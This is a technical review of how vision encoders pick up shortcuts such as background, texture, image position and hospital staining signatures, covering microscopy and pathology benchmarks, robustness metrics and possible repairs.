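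For a DINOv3 encoder trained further on such cells, removing the background raised the share of correct matches found among the ten nearest cells from about 0.30 to 0.38. But *CP-BG-1M* also warns that the choice of score can reverse the ranking of models, since some scores are higher for models that use the shortcut. *Deep Learning for BioImaging* (2026) similarly concludes that common microscopy benchmarks often hide weaknesses in a representation.

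A drop in accuracy after a change of background doesn't always mean the model has a fault. *Robust Context-Aware Object Recognition* (Janouskova, Gavrus and Matas, 2025) gives two examples with CLIP. CLIP called a car a plug in a tight crop but recognised it in the full picture. It recognised an apple in a tight crop but called it a tennis ball in the full picture. The paper also cites an ImageNet experiment in which a classifier trained only on backgrounds correctly classified nearly 75% of the pictures that an object-only classifier got wrong. Changing the background shows how much a model depends on it, and the user has to decide how much dependence is acceptable.

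### When shape and texture disagree

Another well-known test gives a picture the shape of one object and the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. If the model answers "cat", it went by shape, and if it answers "elephant", it went by texture. The standard version has 1,280 such pictures, made with a program that transfers the style of one image to another. The result is the shape bias, which counts only the pictures where the model named one of the two objects:

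shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

Contrastive encoders often score low on shape bias. In *Perceptual Inductive Bias Is What You Need Before Contrastive Learning* (2025), even one of the improved methods based fewer than half of its answers on shape.

*On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) argues that this score can be badly misleading. A model that names the shape in 8% of the pictures and the texture in 2% has a shape bias of 80%. So does a model that names them in 80% and 20%, though it is far better at recognising both. The shape bias can also rise because a model got worse at recognising textures, even if its use of shape did not improve.

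The test also usually restricts the model to a short list of answers. If its first choice is "rabbit" and "rabbit" isn't on the list, its second choice counts instead. Kim and colleagues measured the effect of this restriction on a range of convolutional networks, an older type of vision model, trained on ImageNet. With all of ImageNet's classes available, the networks named the shape in 4% of the pictures and the texture in 21%, a shape bias of about 16%. When the same networks were limited to the short list on the same pictures, the figures were 20% and 30%, a shape bias of about 40%.

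Many of the pictures are hard for people too. Among 88 participants, agreement about the texture was only 0.29, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Kim and colleagues built a replacement test that shows shape and texture in separate pictures and scores each separately, using the full list of classes. Agreement rose to 0.80 for texture and 0.98 for shape.

Texture isn't always a spurious feature. It is a sensible way to recognise a strawberry or coral, for example. A low shape bias suggests that a model may fail on drawings or on objects with an unusual surface, but it doesn't prove that the model learned irrelevant features.

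### Probing for position

Researchers can also train a linear probe to predict the unwanted feature itself, such as the background or the hospital a picture came from, as Stojnić and colleagues did for compression settings. If the probe fails on new pictures, a linear classifier probably can't use the feature either. Even if the probe succeeds, a downstream classifier may ignore the feature.

*What DINO Saw* (Pawlowsky, Vamvakeros and colleagues, 2026) used probes to test whether encoders record a patch's position in the image. Vision transformer encoders need some information about position, because without it they would treat an image as an unordered collection of patches. But a patch of metal in the left half of a microscope image should have much the same representation as an identical patch in the right half.

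The test measures how well a linear rule can predict a patch's horizontal and vertical position from its representation. It used 100 microscope pictures of materials with no preferred direction, chosen so that the content would give few clues about position. In each picture, the rule was fitted to about 2.5% of the patches and tested on the rest. The score, R², is the share of the variation in position that the rule explains. It is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a rule that does no better than guessing the average position. The test was repeated on pictures of random noise, which have no content.

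| Encoder | Training | R², microscope pictures | R², noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 (small) | Self-distillation | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| DINOv2 (small) | Self-distillation | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| Masked autoencoder | Filling in hidden patches | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| SAM | Hidden patches, then supervised segmentation | 0.77 | 0.91 |
| CLIP | Matching with captions | 0.12 | −0.06 |
| Supervised vision transformer | ImageNet labels | 0.07 | −0.05 |

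In the DINO encoders and the masked autoencoder, a few numbers in the representation rose steadily across the picture, for instance from one side to the other, whatever the picture showed. A rule fitted to one microscope picture with DINOv2 still scored 0.59 on a different one.

The masked autoencoder and the supervised transformer have the same size and the same kind of position input, so neither factor can explain the difference between 0.79 and 0.07. Self-supervised training seems to preserve more information about position. But SAM was trained with labels to segment images, and it still scored 0.77. It may have kept position information from its first stage of training, or segmentation may require that information.

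### When position does harm

Pawlowsky and colleagues also describe a case where position is present in a model's features but unused. They trained a linear classifier on DINOv2's features to segment everyday photographs, using a large labelled set. Then they shifted the test photographs, wrapping whatever left one edge around to the opposite edge. A classifier that relied on position should have done much worse, but its overlap score (the measure used in the ADE20k test, here on a scale from 0 to 1) fell only from 0.762 to 0.760. In a large set of photographs, each kind of object appears in many places, so the classifier learns to ignore position.

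Materials scientists often label only a few parts of a picture, scribbling on them to mark the materials, and a classifier labels the rest. If the scribbles for one material happen to lie on the left, the classifier may learn that everything on the left is that material. On pictures of battery electrodes, classifiers using DINOv2's features missed materials in the centre or at the bottom. Clustering can fail in a similar way. On some uniform materials, k-means divided DINOv2's features into horizontal bands or rings.

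To repair this, Pawlowsky and colleagues changed how the encoder receives position. In a transformer, each patch gathers information from the others, and a score determines how much it takes from each. They removed the original position input and used a method called ALiBi, which subtracts a penalty for distance from the score between patches i and j:

score = qᵢ · kⱼ − m · dᵢⱼ

Here qᵢ and kⱼ are lists of numbers computed from the two patches, dᵢⱼ is the distance between them and m is a constant. Distance is measured as if the left edge of the picture joined the right and the top joined the bottom. Every patch then has the same set of distances to the others, so the penalty can't reveal where in the picture a patch lies.

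The altered encoder learned to reproduce the original's representations, with the four numbers most closely tied to position set to zero. R² on the microscope pictures fell from 0.86 to −0.06 for DINOv2 and from 0.97 to −0.31 for DINOv3. An encoder trained the same way, but with a conventional position input instead of ALiBi, learned the bias again, so the extra training alone doesn't explain the drop.

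The repair helped most when labels were scarce. The researchers trained classifiers on scribbles in five pictures of a nickel alloy and tested them on 17 others. With the fewest scribbles, the overlap score was 0.57 with the repaired DINOv2 and 0.29 with the original. With more scribbles, the best scores were 0.75 and 0.69. On everyday photographs, where position had done little harm, the repair made almost no difference (0.769 against 0.762).

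The repair has drawbacks. The repaired encoder needs about three times as much memory for a picture of 1,500 by 1,500 pixels. When the researchers enlarged a picture far beyond the training size, the encoder's features followed local colour and texture more than whole objects. Position can also be useful, for instance in pictures of layered materials.

In *INSID3*, Cuttano, Trivigno and colleagues (2026) found the same problem in DINOv3 while matching objects between pictures. A patch on the left of one picture tended to match patches on the left of another, even when the patches showed unrelated things. This happened mostly in plain areas such as empty backgrounds, where there was little else to match.

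Their remedy needs no training. They pass one picture of random noise through the encoder. Since the noise has no content, the main directions in which its patch representations vary should reflect position. They write these directions as the columns of a matrix B and remove them from every patch representation F:

F̃ = F(I − BBᵀ)

I is the identity matrix, which leaves F unchanged, so the formula subtracts only the part of F that lies along the chosen directions. Cuttano and colleagues remove 500 directions, although the large DINOv3 encoder has only 1,024 numbers per patch. The encoder still got better at finding corresponding points in two pictures, such as the same ear on two different dogs. The share of correctly located points rose by 0.9 to 6.6 percentage points, depending on encoder size and the required precision. Because removing the position information changed the result, this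 is evidence that the encoder's features contained that information and that it affected the matching. They keep the original features for grouping patches within one picture, where position helps.

The reason DINOv3 has a stronger positional bias than DINOv2 is still uncertain. Cuttano and colleagues suspect Gram anchoring, the training step that keeps its patch representations clean. Pawlowsky and colleagues point to its rotary position encoding, which supplies position again at every layer. Neither explanation is enough alone, because DINOv2 has a clear positional bias without Gram anchoring, and EVA02, another encoder with a rotary encoding, scored only 0.09 on the microscope pictures.

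### Do supervised models do better?

Researchers disagree about whether training without labels makes a model more or less robust, partly because they compare very different models. *Vision Models Are More Robust And Fair When Pretrained On Uncurated Images Without Supervision* (Goyal, Duval and colleagues, 2022) reports that it makes models more robust. But the paper's largest encoder had 10 billion parameters and learned from a vast, unfiltered collection of internet pictures, so the advantage could come from its size or its data.

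Newer comparisons have the same difficulty. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Vision Foundation Models on an ImageNet Class-Subset*, Leinberger (2026) used a video game engine to render objects while varying the viewpoint, material, lighting, background and fog, which avoids the artefacts of cutting and pasting. The accuracy of ResNet-50, a standard supervised network, was drastically lower than on ordinary photographs, while DINOv2 and DINOv3 lost much less. But ResNet-50 is an older convolutional network, and the DINO models are transformers that learned from far more pictures, so the gap may not be due to self-supervision.

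Leinberger also compared encoders before and after further training with ImageNet labels, a comparison that keeps the architecture the same. This training often made the encoders respond more to the background, which suggests that labels can introduce a shortcut. However, the extra training also changed the mix of images the encoders learned from.

*On the Surprising Similarities Between Supervised and Self-Supervised Models* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2020) found that the self-supervised networks it tested shared supervised networks' preference for texture and made many of the same mistakes. These self-supervised networks were convolutional and predated the DINO family, so the result may not apply to current encoders.

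Other evidence favours supervised models. In the audits by Kauffmann and colleagues, the supervised network was less sensitive to the inserted logo than CLIP was, and it focused more on the fish than the label-free encoders did. Some of the pathology results in the next section also favour supervised models.

Shi, Torr and colleagues (2022) ran a more closely controlled comparison in *How Robust is Unsupervised Representation Learning to Distribution Shift?* They trained three self-supervised methods, four autoencoders and a supervised network on the same pictures with the same augmentations, but tuned some settings, including the size of the representation, separately for each method.

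In one experiment by Shi and colleagues, each picture combined a handwritten digit with a small photograph. During training, a 0 always came with a car and a 1 always came with a plane, so the digit alone predicted the label. In the test pictures, the pairing was random. They froze each encoder and fitted a linear classifier twice, once to the original pairs and once to random pairs. The table shows how often the classifier identified the photograph correctly in the test pictures, where guessing would give 50%. The first column of results is calculated from the differences they report.

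| Encoder | Classifier fitted to original pairs | Classifier refitted to random pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Self-supervised (average of three) | 51.3% | 86.1% |
| Autoencoder (average of four) | 50.6% | 79.9% |
| Supervised | 50.7% | 51.5% |

Before refitting, all the classifiers relied on the digit and did no better than chance on the photograph. The label-free encoders had kept information about the photograph that a new classifier could use, but the supervised encoder had lost nearly all of it. Shi and colleagues also found that the label-free methods did better on tissue slides and satellite images when the label was made to depend completely on where the image came from.

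The SimSiam encoder trained on Waterbirds seems to contradict this, because refitting failed there but usually works for supervised networks. The strength of the correlation may explain the difference. In Shi and colleagues' experiment, the digit perfectly predicted the label, so the supervised network didn't need to learn about cars and planes. On Waterbirds, the background doesn't match the bird in about 5% of the training pictures, and a supervised network has to learn something about the birds to classify those correctly. SimSiam trains without labels, so the mismatched pictures don't force it to learn about the birds.

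Label-free encoders don't always retain information about the photograph, either. SimCLR reached 85.8% in Shi and colleagues' test, but it lost all information about the objects in Zhang and colleagues' similar experiment with ten kinds of object. Shi and colleagues' task was easier because it used only two kinds, planes and cars, which an encoder might tell apart largely by the blue of the sky.

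The controlled results therefore support the claim that a label-free encoder can preserve a feature that a supervised one discards when another feature predicts the labels perfectly. They don't support a general ranking of the two kinds of encoder. To benefit from the preserved feature, the user needs labelled pictures in which the two features don't always occur together. With the original pairs, the label-free encoders did no better than the supervised one.

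## Why do pathology models recognise the hospital as well as the disease?

An encoder that preserves information for later use also preserves unwanted details, which in pathology include the medical centre a slide came from. Large public collections record both the diagnosis and the medical centre for each slide, so researchers can measure how strongly each shapes a representation.

Pathologists diagnose cancer by examining thin slices of tissue under a microscope. A scanner turns each slide into an image that can exceed 10 billion pixels. That is too large for an encoder to process whole, so software cuts the image into small squares called tiles. The encoder turns each tile into a numerical representation, and a second model combines these representations when the diagnosis is for the whole slide. Most of these encoders learn without labels, and one was trained this way on 3.1 million slides.

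### The signature of a hospital

Tissue is almost colourless, so laboratories stain it with haematoxylin, which turns cell nuclei blue-purple, and eosin, which turns most of the rest pink. The colours vary with the staining fluids, the procedure and how the laboratory prepared the tissue. Scanners add differences in colour and resolution. *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models* (Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens, 2026) shows sample tiles from Camelyon, a collection of lymph-node slides from breast cancer patients. The tiles from Utrecht are much more purple than those from Nijmegen, and the two hospitals also used scanners from different manufacturers.

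It is often unclear which of these differences affects a model. Evaluations rarely trace a change in performance to a measurable property of the stain, according to *A protocol for evaluating robustness to H&E staining variation* (Schoenpflug, van den Berg and colleagues, 2026).

Colour is only part of an institution's signature. In *Unveiling Institution-Specific Bias in Pathology Foundation Models*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested three encoders, UNI, Prov-GigaPath and Virchow, before and after stain normalisation, which adjusts the colours of every image towards a common standard. On breast cancer tiles from 13 institutions, a classifier built on UNI's representation identified the institution 67.5% of the time before normalisation and 50.0% afterwards. On colon cancer tiles from nine institutions, accuracy with Virchow didn't fall (53.7% before, 54.9% after).

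Lin and colleagues also trained a network specifically to recognise institutions. Its features could then be used to distinguish three institutions from a different collection with 95% accuracy. Hospitals therefore seem to differ from one another in similar ways, so a network trained to detect these differences can also detect them between hospitals outside its training data.

### Why training preserves the signature

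Two views of the same tile share a stain and a scanner, and tiles from other hospitals have different ones. The hospital's signature is therefore useful for matching views, because it survives most augmentations and varies across the collection. If a SimCLR batch came in equal parts from 16 hospitals, recognising the hospital would supply 4 of the roughly 14 bits needed to pick out the partner view. Random colour changes make the stain a less reliable clue, but they don't hide the differences that remain after stain normalisation.

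Most pathology encoders are trained with DINOv2's method, which doesn't use negative examples as contrastive learning does. Like contrastive learning, though, it rewards the encoder for keeping whatever two views of an image share, and that always includes the hospital's signature.

Lin and colleagues suggest that collecting slides from many institutions increases the risk, but their figures give this little support. By their count, Virchow's training slides came from one institution, UNI's from three and Prov-GigaPath's from 28. When they tested the encoders on lung cancer tiles from 12 institutions, accuracy in identifying the institution was 52.0% for Virchow, 71.7% for UNI and 59.1% for Prov-GigaPath. The encoders differ in many other ways, so comparing three of them can't show whether the number of institutions matters.

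The signature becomes a shortcut when the hospital predicts the diagnosis. If a cancer centre supplies most of the tumours in a training set and a general hospital supplies most of the healthy tissue, a classifier can do well by recognising the cancer centre, much as the COVID-19 classifier used the marks on NIH X-rays.

### Counting similar tiles

To find out which property dominates a representation, de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, examined the tiles that each encoder represents most similarly. They took 2,000 tiles from The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a public collection, covering five cancer types and five medical centres. For each tile, they found the 50 nearest neighbours and computed a robustness index:

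R = (neighbours with the same cancer type) / (neighbours from the same centre)

Both counts are totals over all the tiles. Suppose a breast cancer tile from hospital A has ten neighbours. Four are breast cancer tiles from hospital A, two are breast cancer tiles from other hospitals, three are tiles of other cancers from hospital A, and one is a tile of another cancer from another hospital. Six neighbours share the cancer type and seven share the hospital, so for this tile alone R is 6/7, or about 0.86.

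Of the ten pathology encoders tested, only Virchow2 scored above 1, at 1.2. UNI2-h and the original Virchow scored 0.93, UNI 0.88, Phikon 0.84 and its successor Phikon-v2 0.74. An encoder that arranged the tiles at random would score about 1, because a random pair of tiles from this data set has a 21% chance of sharing a cancer type and the same chance of sharing a centre. Most of the encoders therefore gave more prominence to the centre than to the cancer type. The five cancers also come from five different organs, so the encoders could separate them by distinguishing breast from liver, for example, without recognising a tumour within one kind of tissue.

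Linear classifiers gave similar results. With Phikon-v2, they identified the centre 99.3% of the time and the cancer type 83.0%. For all ten encoders, accuracy was at least 93% for the centre and at most 83% for the cancer type.

De Jong and colleagues then examined the mistakes of a classifier that assigns each tile the most common cancer type among its neighbours. For each mistake, they checked which centre the misleading neighbours came from. They limited this analysis to breast and colon cancer, for which all five centres had supplied tiles, so by chance a fifth of the misleading neighbours should have come from the tile's own centre. With Phikon-v2, more than 95% of the closest misleading neighbours did.

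### The same slides with and without labels

Large pathology encoders differ in their size, data and training, so comparing them can't show whether label-free training is responsible. Lin and colleagues therefore trained two small vision transformers on the same TCGA tiles from 27 cancer types, one with DINOv2's method and the other with cancer-type labels. They then tested how well a classifier could identify the institution from each encoder's representations of lung and kidney cancers that neither encoder had seen.

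| Encoder | Lung, 12 institutions | Kidney, 8 institutions |
|---|---|---|
| Self-supervised | 79.3% | 88.0% |
| Supervised | 68.4% | 80.9% |

With the same architecture and images, self-supervised training preserved more information about the institution than supervised training did. The supervised encoder still kept a great deal of it, so labels only reduce the problem. The comparison didn't test either encoder on diagnosis, so it doesn't show which would make fewer diagnostic errors.

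This is compatible with the tissue-slide result of Shi and colleagues, which favoured label-free encoders, because they measured how well the disease could be recovered, while Lin and colleagues measured how well the institution could be.

### Reversing the link between hospital and diagnosis

In a harsher test, Lin and colleagues trained classifiers on slides in which each institution supplied only one class. In the test slides, they reversed the pairing, so that an institution that had supplied only one subtype of cancer now supplied only the other. For comparison, they also trained and tested classifiers on an ordinary split in which institutions supplied both classes. These are the results for UNI:

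| Task | Ordinary split | Pairing reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Lung cancer subtype | 94.3% | 79.6% |
| Kidney cancer subtype | 94.7% | 69.2% |
| Soft-tissue cancer subtype | 94.0% | 22.4% |
| IDH1 mutation in brain tumours | 91.1% | 29.2% |
| TP53 mutation in lung cancer | 67.0% | 29.2% |

The last three tasks each have two possible answers, so guessing would be right about half the time. A score of 22.4% means the classifier usually gave the answer that was paired with that institution in training.

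No hospital network would reverse its patients in this way. A more realistic test used slides from new institutions, after training on both classes from every training institution. UNI's accuracy for lung cancer subtypes fell only from 94.8% to 93.3%. Its accuracy for IDH1 mutations fell from 91.8% to 75.9%, and for TP53 mutations from 68.8% to 50.1%, no better than guessing. Mutations leave subtler traces in the tissue than subtypes do, so a classifier that can barely detect them can improve its predictions more by using features specific to the hospital. Lin and colleagues point out that published accuracies for such tasks may be too high if the training and test slides come from the same institutions.

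They also tested CONCH, an encoder trained to match pathology images with text. When they reversed the pairing, CONCH's accuracy for lung cancer subtypes fell only from 93.3% to 90.2%, while Virchow's fell from 92.1% to 77.3%. Yet a classifier could identify a lung tile's institution more accurately from CONCH's representation (63.0%) than from Virchow's (52.0%). How accurately a classifier can identify the hospital from a representation is therefore an unreliable guide to how much the hospital will bias a disease classifier that uses the same representation.

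### From an index to a margin

Neighbours that share both a tile's cancer type and its hospital can raise De Jong's index, even though they don't show whether the encoder grouped them by cancer or by hospital. If the breast cancer tile had another 40 such neighbours, its index would rise from 6/7 (0.86) to 46/47 (0.98).

Kömen, de Jong and colleagues (2026) changed the formula in *Towards robust foundation models for digital pathology*, which introduced a public benchmark called PathoROB. It covers 28 biological classes and 34 medical centres. The new index uses only the neighbours that match in one respect and differ in the other:

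RI = SO / (SO + OS)

SO is the number of neighbours with the same biology from another centre, and OS is the number with other biology from the same centre. In the example, SO is 2 and OS is 3, so the index is 0.4 with or without the extra 40. This index runs from 0 to 1, so its values aren't comparable with de Jong's.

The models' rankings also depend on which slides are used. Virchow and UNI2-h tie on de Jong's index. On PathoROB's TCGA slides, UNI2-h leads by 0.803 to 0.761, but on Camelyon, where the task is to distinguish tumour from normal tissue, Virchow leads by 0.751 to 0.544.

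Grisi and colleagues identified a further problem with the new index. PathoROB sets the number of neighbours according to how well they predict the biology, which gives 11 on Camelyon. But most tiles have so many close neighbours with the same biology and from the same centre that the first informative neighbour typically appears at about rank 149. Tiles with no informative neighbour among the first 11 drop out of the calculation. Only 10% to 46% of Camelyon's tiles contribute to the score, depending on the encoder, so different encoders are scored on different tiles.

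Their alternative, the Cross-confounder Robustness Margin (CRoMa), searches outward from each tile until it finds five neighbours of each kind, leaving out tiles from the same slide. It then compares the average distances:

margin = (d_OS − d_SO) / (d_OS + d_SO)

If a tile's neighbours from the same centre but with different biology are 0.3 away on average, and those from another centre but with the same biology are 0.2 away, the margin is 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. A negative margin means that the centre outweighs the biology for that tile. Because every tile gets a margin, researchers can see how many tiles have a negative one as well as what the typical margin is. The table shows some of the results for Camelyon.

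| Encoder | Index (RI) | Tiles used by the index | Median margin | Tiles with a margin of 0 or less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virchow2 | 0.81 | 31% | 0.20 | 12.9% |
| CONCH | 0.66 | 36% | 0.20 | 22.5% |
| GenBio-PathFM | 0.84 | 38% | 0.19 | 9.2% |
| Midnight-12k | 0.48 | 20% | 0.11 | 35.4% |
| H-optimus-1 | 0.66 | 17% | 0.08 | 21.9% |
| Hibou-L | 0.01 | 12% | −0.44 | 99.3% |
| DINOv2 (everyday photographs) | 0.56 | 68% | 0.05 | 34.5% |

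Among the 20 pathology encoders, CONCH ties for first by median margin but comes seventh by the index. It has the same index as H-optimus-1 and about the same share of tiles with a margin of zero or less, but its typical tile has a much larger margin. Midnight-12k comes seventh by median margin on Camelyon and first on the other two data sets. One of those comes from TCGA, the only collection Midnight-12k was trained on, which may have helped it there.

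Such disagreements are exceptions. On Camelyon, the two measures ranked the encoders in nearly the same order (a rank correlation of 0.95). So did a much simpler measure, the accuracy of predicting the centre from a tile's nearest neighbours, which had a rank correlation of −0.94 with the median margin. Unlike a trained linear classifier, a nearest-neighbour test only picks up what is prominent in the representation. The margin's main advantage is that it shows which tiles are at risk. *Nanopath* (2026), a project for training small pathology encoders quickly, has replaced the index with the margin in its evaluation, citing the index's changing selection of tiles as a reason.

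A good margin doesn't make an encoder useful. DINOv2, trained on everyday photographs, had a higher median margin than 11 of the 20 pathology encoders, but its nearest neighbours distinguished tumour from normal tissue less well than those of any of the 20.

### Can a classifier ignore the hospital?

De Jong and colleagues discuss the objection that slides from different hospitals really look different, so a good encoder should record the difference and leave the downstream classifier to ignore it. The Camelyon results partly support this, since nearest neighbours identified tumours with 93% to 99% accuracy in all 20 pathology encoders while also identifying the centre with at least 91% accuracy. In *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation on the performance of pathology foundation models*, Chai, Chen and colleagues (2026) found encouraging robustness in controlled staining and scanning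 tests on soft-tissue tumours, particularly when the training data included a few slides with varied stains.

Whether the classifier ignores the hospital depends on its training data. Grisi and colleagues measured this with a procedure from PathoROB. They trained linear classifiers on data sets in which the link between centre and diagnosis ranged from V = 0, where the two are independent, to V = 1, where the centre determines the diagnosis. Every data set had the same number of slides or tiles from each centre and the same number with each diagnosis. Only the combinations of centre and diagnosis changed, so a loss of accuracy can't come from having fewer examples. The test data were balanced.

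They expressed the change as a share of the accuracy above chance that the classifier had at V = 0:

g(V) = (accuracy at V − accuracy at 0) / (accuracy at 0 − chance)

A model whose accuracy falls from 95% to 79.2% on a two-class task loses about 35% of its accuracy above chance, while one that falls from 60% to 50% loses all of it. On 1,000 prostate biopsies from two centres, the average loss over the whole range was 24.5% for Prov-GigaPath's whole-slide encoder and 18.9% for TITAN, but 7.8% for PRISM and 6.5% for MOOZY.

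The loss of accuracy depends on the encoder as well as the data. On all three tile data sets, encoders with a higher median margin lost less accuracy (rank correlations of 0.88 to 0.93). When the centre always matches the diagnosis, a classifier can fit the training labels using either, and it tends to rely on whichever is more prominent. The relationship was weaker at centres absent from the training data (0.64 to 0.85), where other differences also affect accuracy. A higher margin doesn't always mean a smaller loss, since MOOZY lost the least accuracy on the biopsies despite a slightly negative median margin.

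Another argument for keeping the signature is that it can be medically informative. Hospitals treat different patients, and if one receives more advanced cases, a slide from there is more likely to show an advanced cancer. A model that uses this pattern will be right more often while the pattern lasts. But it learns nothing about the individual patient from the stain, and it can make errors when the hospital changes its scanner or its referrals. If the hospital's patient mix matters, developers can give it to the model as a separate input and check its effect.

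Differences between patients make it harder to remove the hospital signal without losing information about disease, as de Jong and colleagues explain. Because cancer risk varies between hospitals, the directions in a representation that encode the hospital probably overlap with those that encode disease. If the two are 45 degrees apart, subtracting the hospital direction also removes half of the squared distance between tumour and normal tissue.

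### What the repairs cost

Stain normalisation, the oldest fix, has mixed effects. In Lin and colleagues' kidney test with the pairing reversed, it raised Prov-GigaPath's accuracy on tiles from 52.1% to 63.9% and Virchow's from 52.6% to 57.2%, but lowered UNI's from 72.2% to 58.9%. UNI's drop probably isn't due to lost diagnostic information, because its accuracy at new institutions barely changed (89.7% before normalisation, 89.2% after).

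Lin and colleagues had more success fine-tuning UNI on diagnostic labels with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additional ones. With the pairing reversed, accuracy rose from 44.6% to 65.5% on lung tiles and from 72.2% to 84.5% on kidney tiles, still below the 74.1% and 94.4% on the ordinary split. This method requires labels and adapts the encoder to one task, and they didn't test whether it removes information useful for other tasks.

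Distillation trains a small network to reproduce the output of a large one. H0-mini, distilled from H-optimus-0, had a median margin of 0.17 on Camelyon, compared with 0.05 for the original. Its nearest neighbours identified tumours slightly less well (96.9% against 98.2%), which suggests a small loss of diagnostic information. But H0-mini has less than a tenth as many parameters, so its size could also explain the loss.

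Other methods try to remove the hospital's signature from a representation after the encoder has produced it. One *Nanopath* encoder removes the directions that respond to artificial changes in colour and brightness. Its overall score rose from 0.659 to 0.668, but its developers changed several other settings at the same time, so the removal may not explain the increase.

Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026), in *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, doubt that subtraction is enough. When they plotted H-optimus-0's representations of the same tissue from seven scanners, each scanner seemed to shift all the tiles by the same amount, which would be easy to subtract. But after they fine-tuned the encoder, searches for the same piece of tissue across scanners gave better matches, even in layers well before the output. They take this as evidence that the whole network has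 to change, although they didn't compare their method directly with subtraction.

Their fine-tuning needs no labels, but they don't disclose the training objective. The average PathoROB index of the ten encoders they fine-tuned rose from 0.72 to 0.87. The change was especially clear for Phikon-v2 on Camelyon. Before fine-tuning, k-means grouped the tiles partly by medical centre and not at all by whether they contained a tumour. Afterwards, the groups largely matched whether the tiles contained a tumour and hardly reflected the centre, even though the fine-tuning data included none of the five centres.

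Filiot and colleagues report that they observed no trade-off for this robustness and that performance improved by 43%. The 43% refers to the encoders' combined rankings on three benchmarks, and the underlying gains are much smaller. The average score on slide-level tasks rose from 54.9 to 56.6, and the average correlation between predicted and measured gene activity rose from 0.398 to 0.411.

Some results got worse after fine-tuning. H0-mini's accuracy in linear classification of tiles fell from 83.5% to 82.4%, and GenBio-PathFM's correlation for gene activity in skin cancer fell from 0.672 to 0.647. On a test for HER2, a protein that guides breast cancer treatment, UNI2-h's score fell from 66.6 to 63.8, where guessing scores 50. Five of the ten encoders did worse on HER2 and five did better, so some of these changes may be due to chance. A lower score could also mean that the original encoder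 had benefited from recognising the hospital. To distinguish this from a real loss of diagnostic information, researchers would have to repeat the tests at hospitals that supplied none of the classifier's training slides.

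## How does human review of training images help?

People influence label-free training long before anyone reviews the data. A photographer who sees a gull usually points the camera at it, waits until it fills much of the frame and deletes the blurred shots. Someone uploads a few of the rest, and dataset developers filter what they download. In pathology, doctors decide which tissue to remove and laboratories decide which slides to scan.

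### Human choices in unlabelled data

Lao (2026) argues in *Position*, a paper for the machine learning conference ICML, that "unlabelled" doesn't mean "unsupervised". Lao's examples include ordinary image search results, where tigers mostly stand in the middle of the frame in a few standard poses and cups often have their handles on the right. An encoder trained on such pictures learns these patterns too, although nobody labelled them.

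Some training methods depend on these habits. Matching two crops of a picture makes sense if both crops show the same thing, which is likely when one object fills the frame but less so in a street scene or a microscope image. Lao's plot of ImageNet linear-probe accuracy for DINO-family encoders shows that accuracy rose as the encoders learned from more pictures centred on an object, but dropped when the extra pictures were more generic. Lao attributes the drop to a mismatch between the pictures and the training method.

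The test may explain part of the drop. ImageNet photographs mostly show one prominent object, so they favour encoders that learned from similar photographs, and a test on crowded scenes might give a different result. The plot also covers two generations of DINO, which differ in more than their data. Centring the subject can help an encoder learn about gulls but make it harder to learn about a fish held by an angler.

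Some regularities in unlabelled images don't come from human preferences. When a camera moves sideways, nearby objects shift further across the picture than distant ones, so a network can learn about depth by comparing frames. In a video of a beach, the pixels of a walking gull move together while the sand stays still, which separates the gull from its background whatever their brightness. Someone chose where to point the camera, but the same geometry would apply wherever it pointed. Lao accepts that geometry, motion, time and physical interaction provide useful signals, and asks only that researchers state which assumptions their methods need.

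Lao proposes a short checklist for papers on label-free learning. Researchers would report which pretrained encoder they used, whether they trained it further, and what data it had learned from. They would also describe how they collected and filtered their own images, which changes their augmentations teach the encoder to ignore, and whether they tuned anything on the test data. Lao includes pretrained encoders because authors often rely on them even when they call a method unsupervised. Among 287 papers with "unsupervised" in the title at CVPR, a large computer vision conference, the share that relied on an outside encoder grew steadily between 2020 and 2025. A few families, including DINO and CLIP, supplied many of these encoders, so a flaw in one could affect a lot of research.

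The checklist describes a collection as a whole. A user could learn from it that most pictures are centred on an object, but would need a record for each picture to learn that most of the birds are on dark backgrounds.

### Starting with the records

Before looking at any pictures, reviewers can list each image's source, camera or scanner, and date. They then mark whether the intended object appears in each image of a random sample. Suppose 450 of the 500 pictures from camera A contain birds, but only 50 of the 500 from camera B do. Someone could then guess from the camera alone whether a picture contains a bird, with 90% accuracy. Any encoder whose features identify the camera would give a bird classifier the same shortcut.

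This check would have exposed the problem with the COVID-19 scans. Using only each scan's source, a rule that labels every NIH scan negative and every other scan positive would correctly classify all the positives and 93.8% of the negatives in the training set, for a class-balanced accuracy of about 97%.

Reviewers can run the same check on simple properties of the image. *Deep Learning for BioImaging* uses the mean, spread and skewness of each colour channel as a baseline, as well as untrained networks with random weights. In a considerable share of its microscopy tests, simple baselines did about as well as leading models. If average brightness finds birds almost as well as a trained encoder, the collection probably contains a brightness shortcut, and a high score on it is weak evidence that the encoder recognises birds.

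Records contain only what someone thought to write down. In microscopy, for example, the batch and a sample's position on the plate can affect the image, but a table that lists only the microscope would include neither. The entries can also be wrong or incomplete.

### Looking at neighbours and clusters

The next step is to look at pictures that an encoder treats as similar. A reviewer might take a photograph of a gull at dusk and display its ten nearest neighbours. If they are all dark and half of them are empty streets, the encoder has probably matched the pictures by their lighting. Shared backgrounds, printed text and logos show up in the same way. To cover more of the collection, the reviewer can group the pictures into clusters and look at perhaps 20 random ones from each.

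A sample of 20 images is enough to find common features but not rare ones. If a fifth of the images in a cluster have a watermark, the chance that none of the 20 has one is only about 1%. If one image in a hundred has a watermark, that chance is 82%, and the reviewer would need to look at about 300 images to have a 95% chance of seeing one.

*RudolfV* (Dippel, Feulner and colleagues, 2024) describes how pathologists reviewed a collection of 133,998 slides in this way. The researchers trained an encoder, also called RudolfV, on these slides, which came from more than 15 laboratories and six types of scanner. They used pathologists' advice and each slide's laboratory, tissue type and stain to sort the slides into 31 groups. They then drew training images equally from every group, so that a laboratory with many slides couldn't dominate the training merely by its size.

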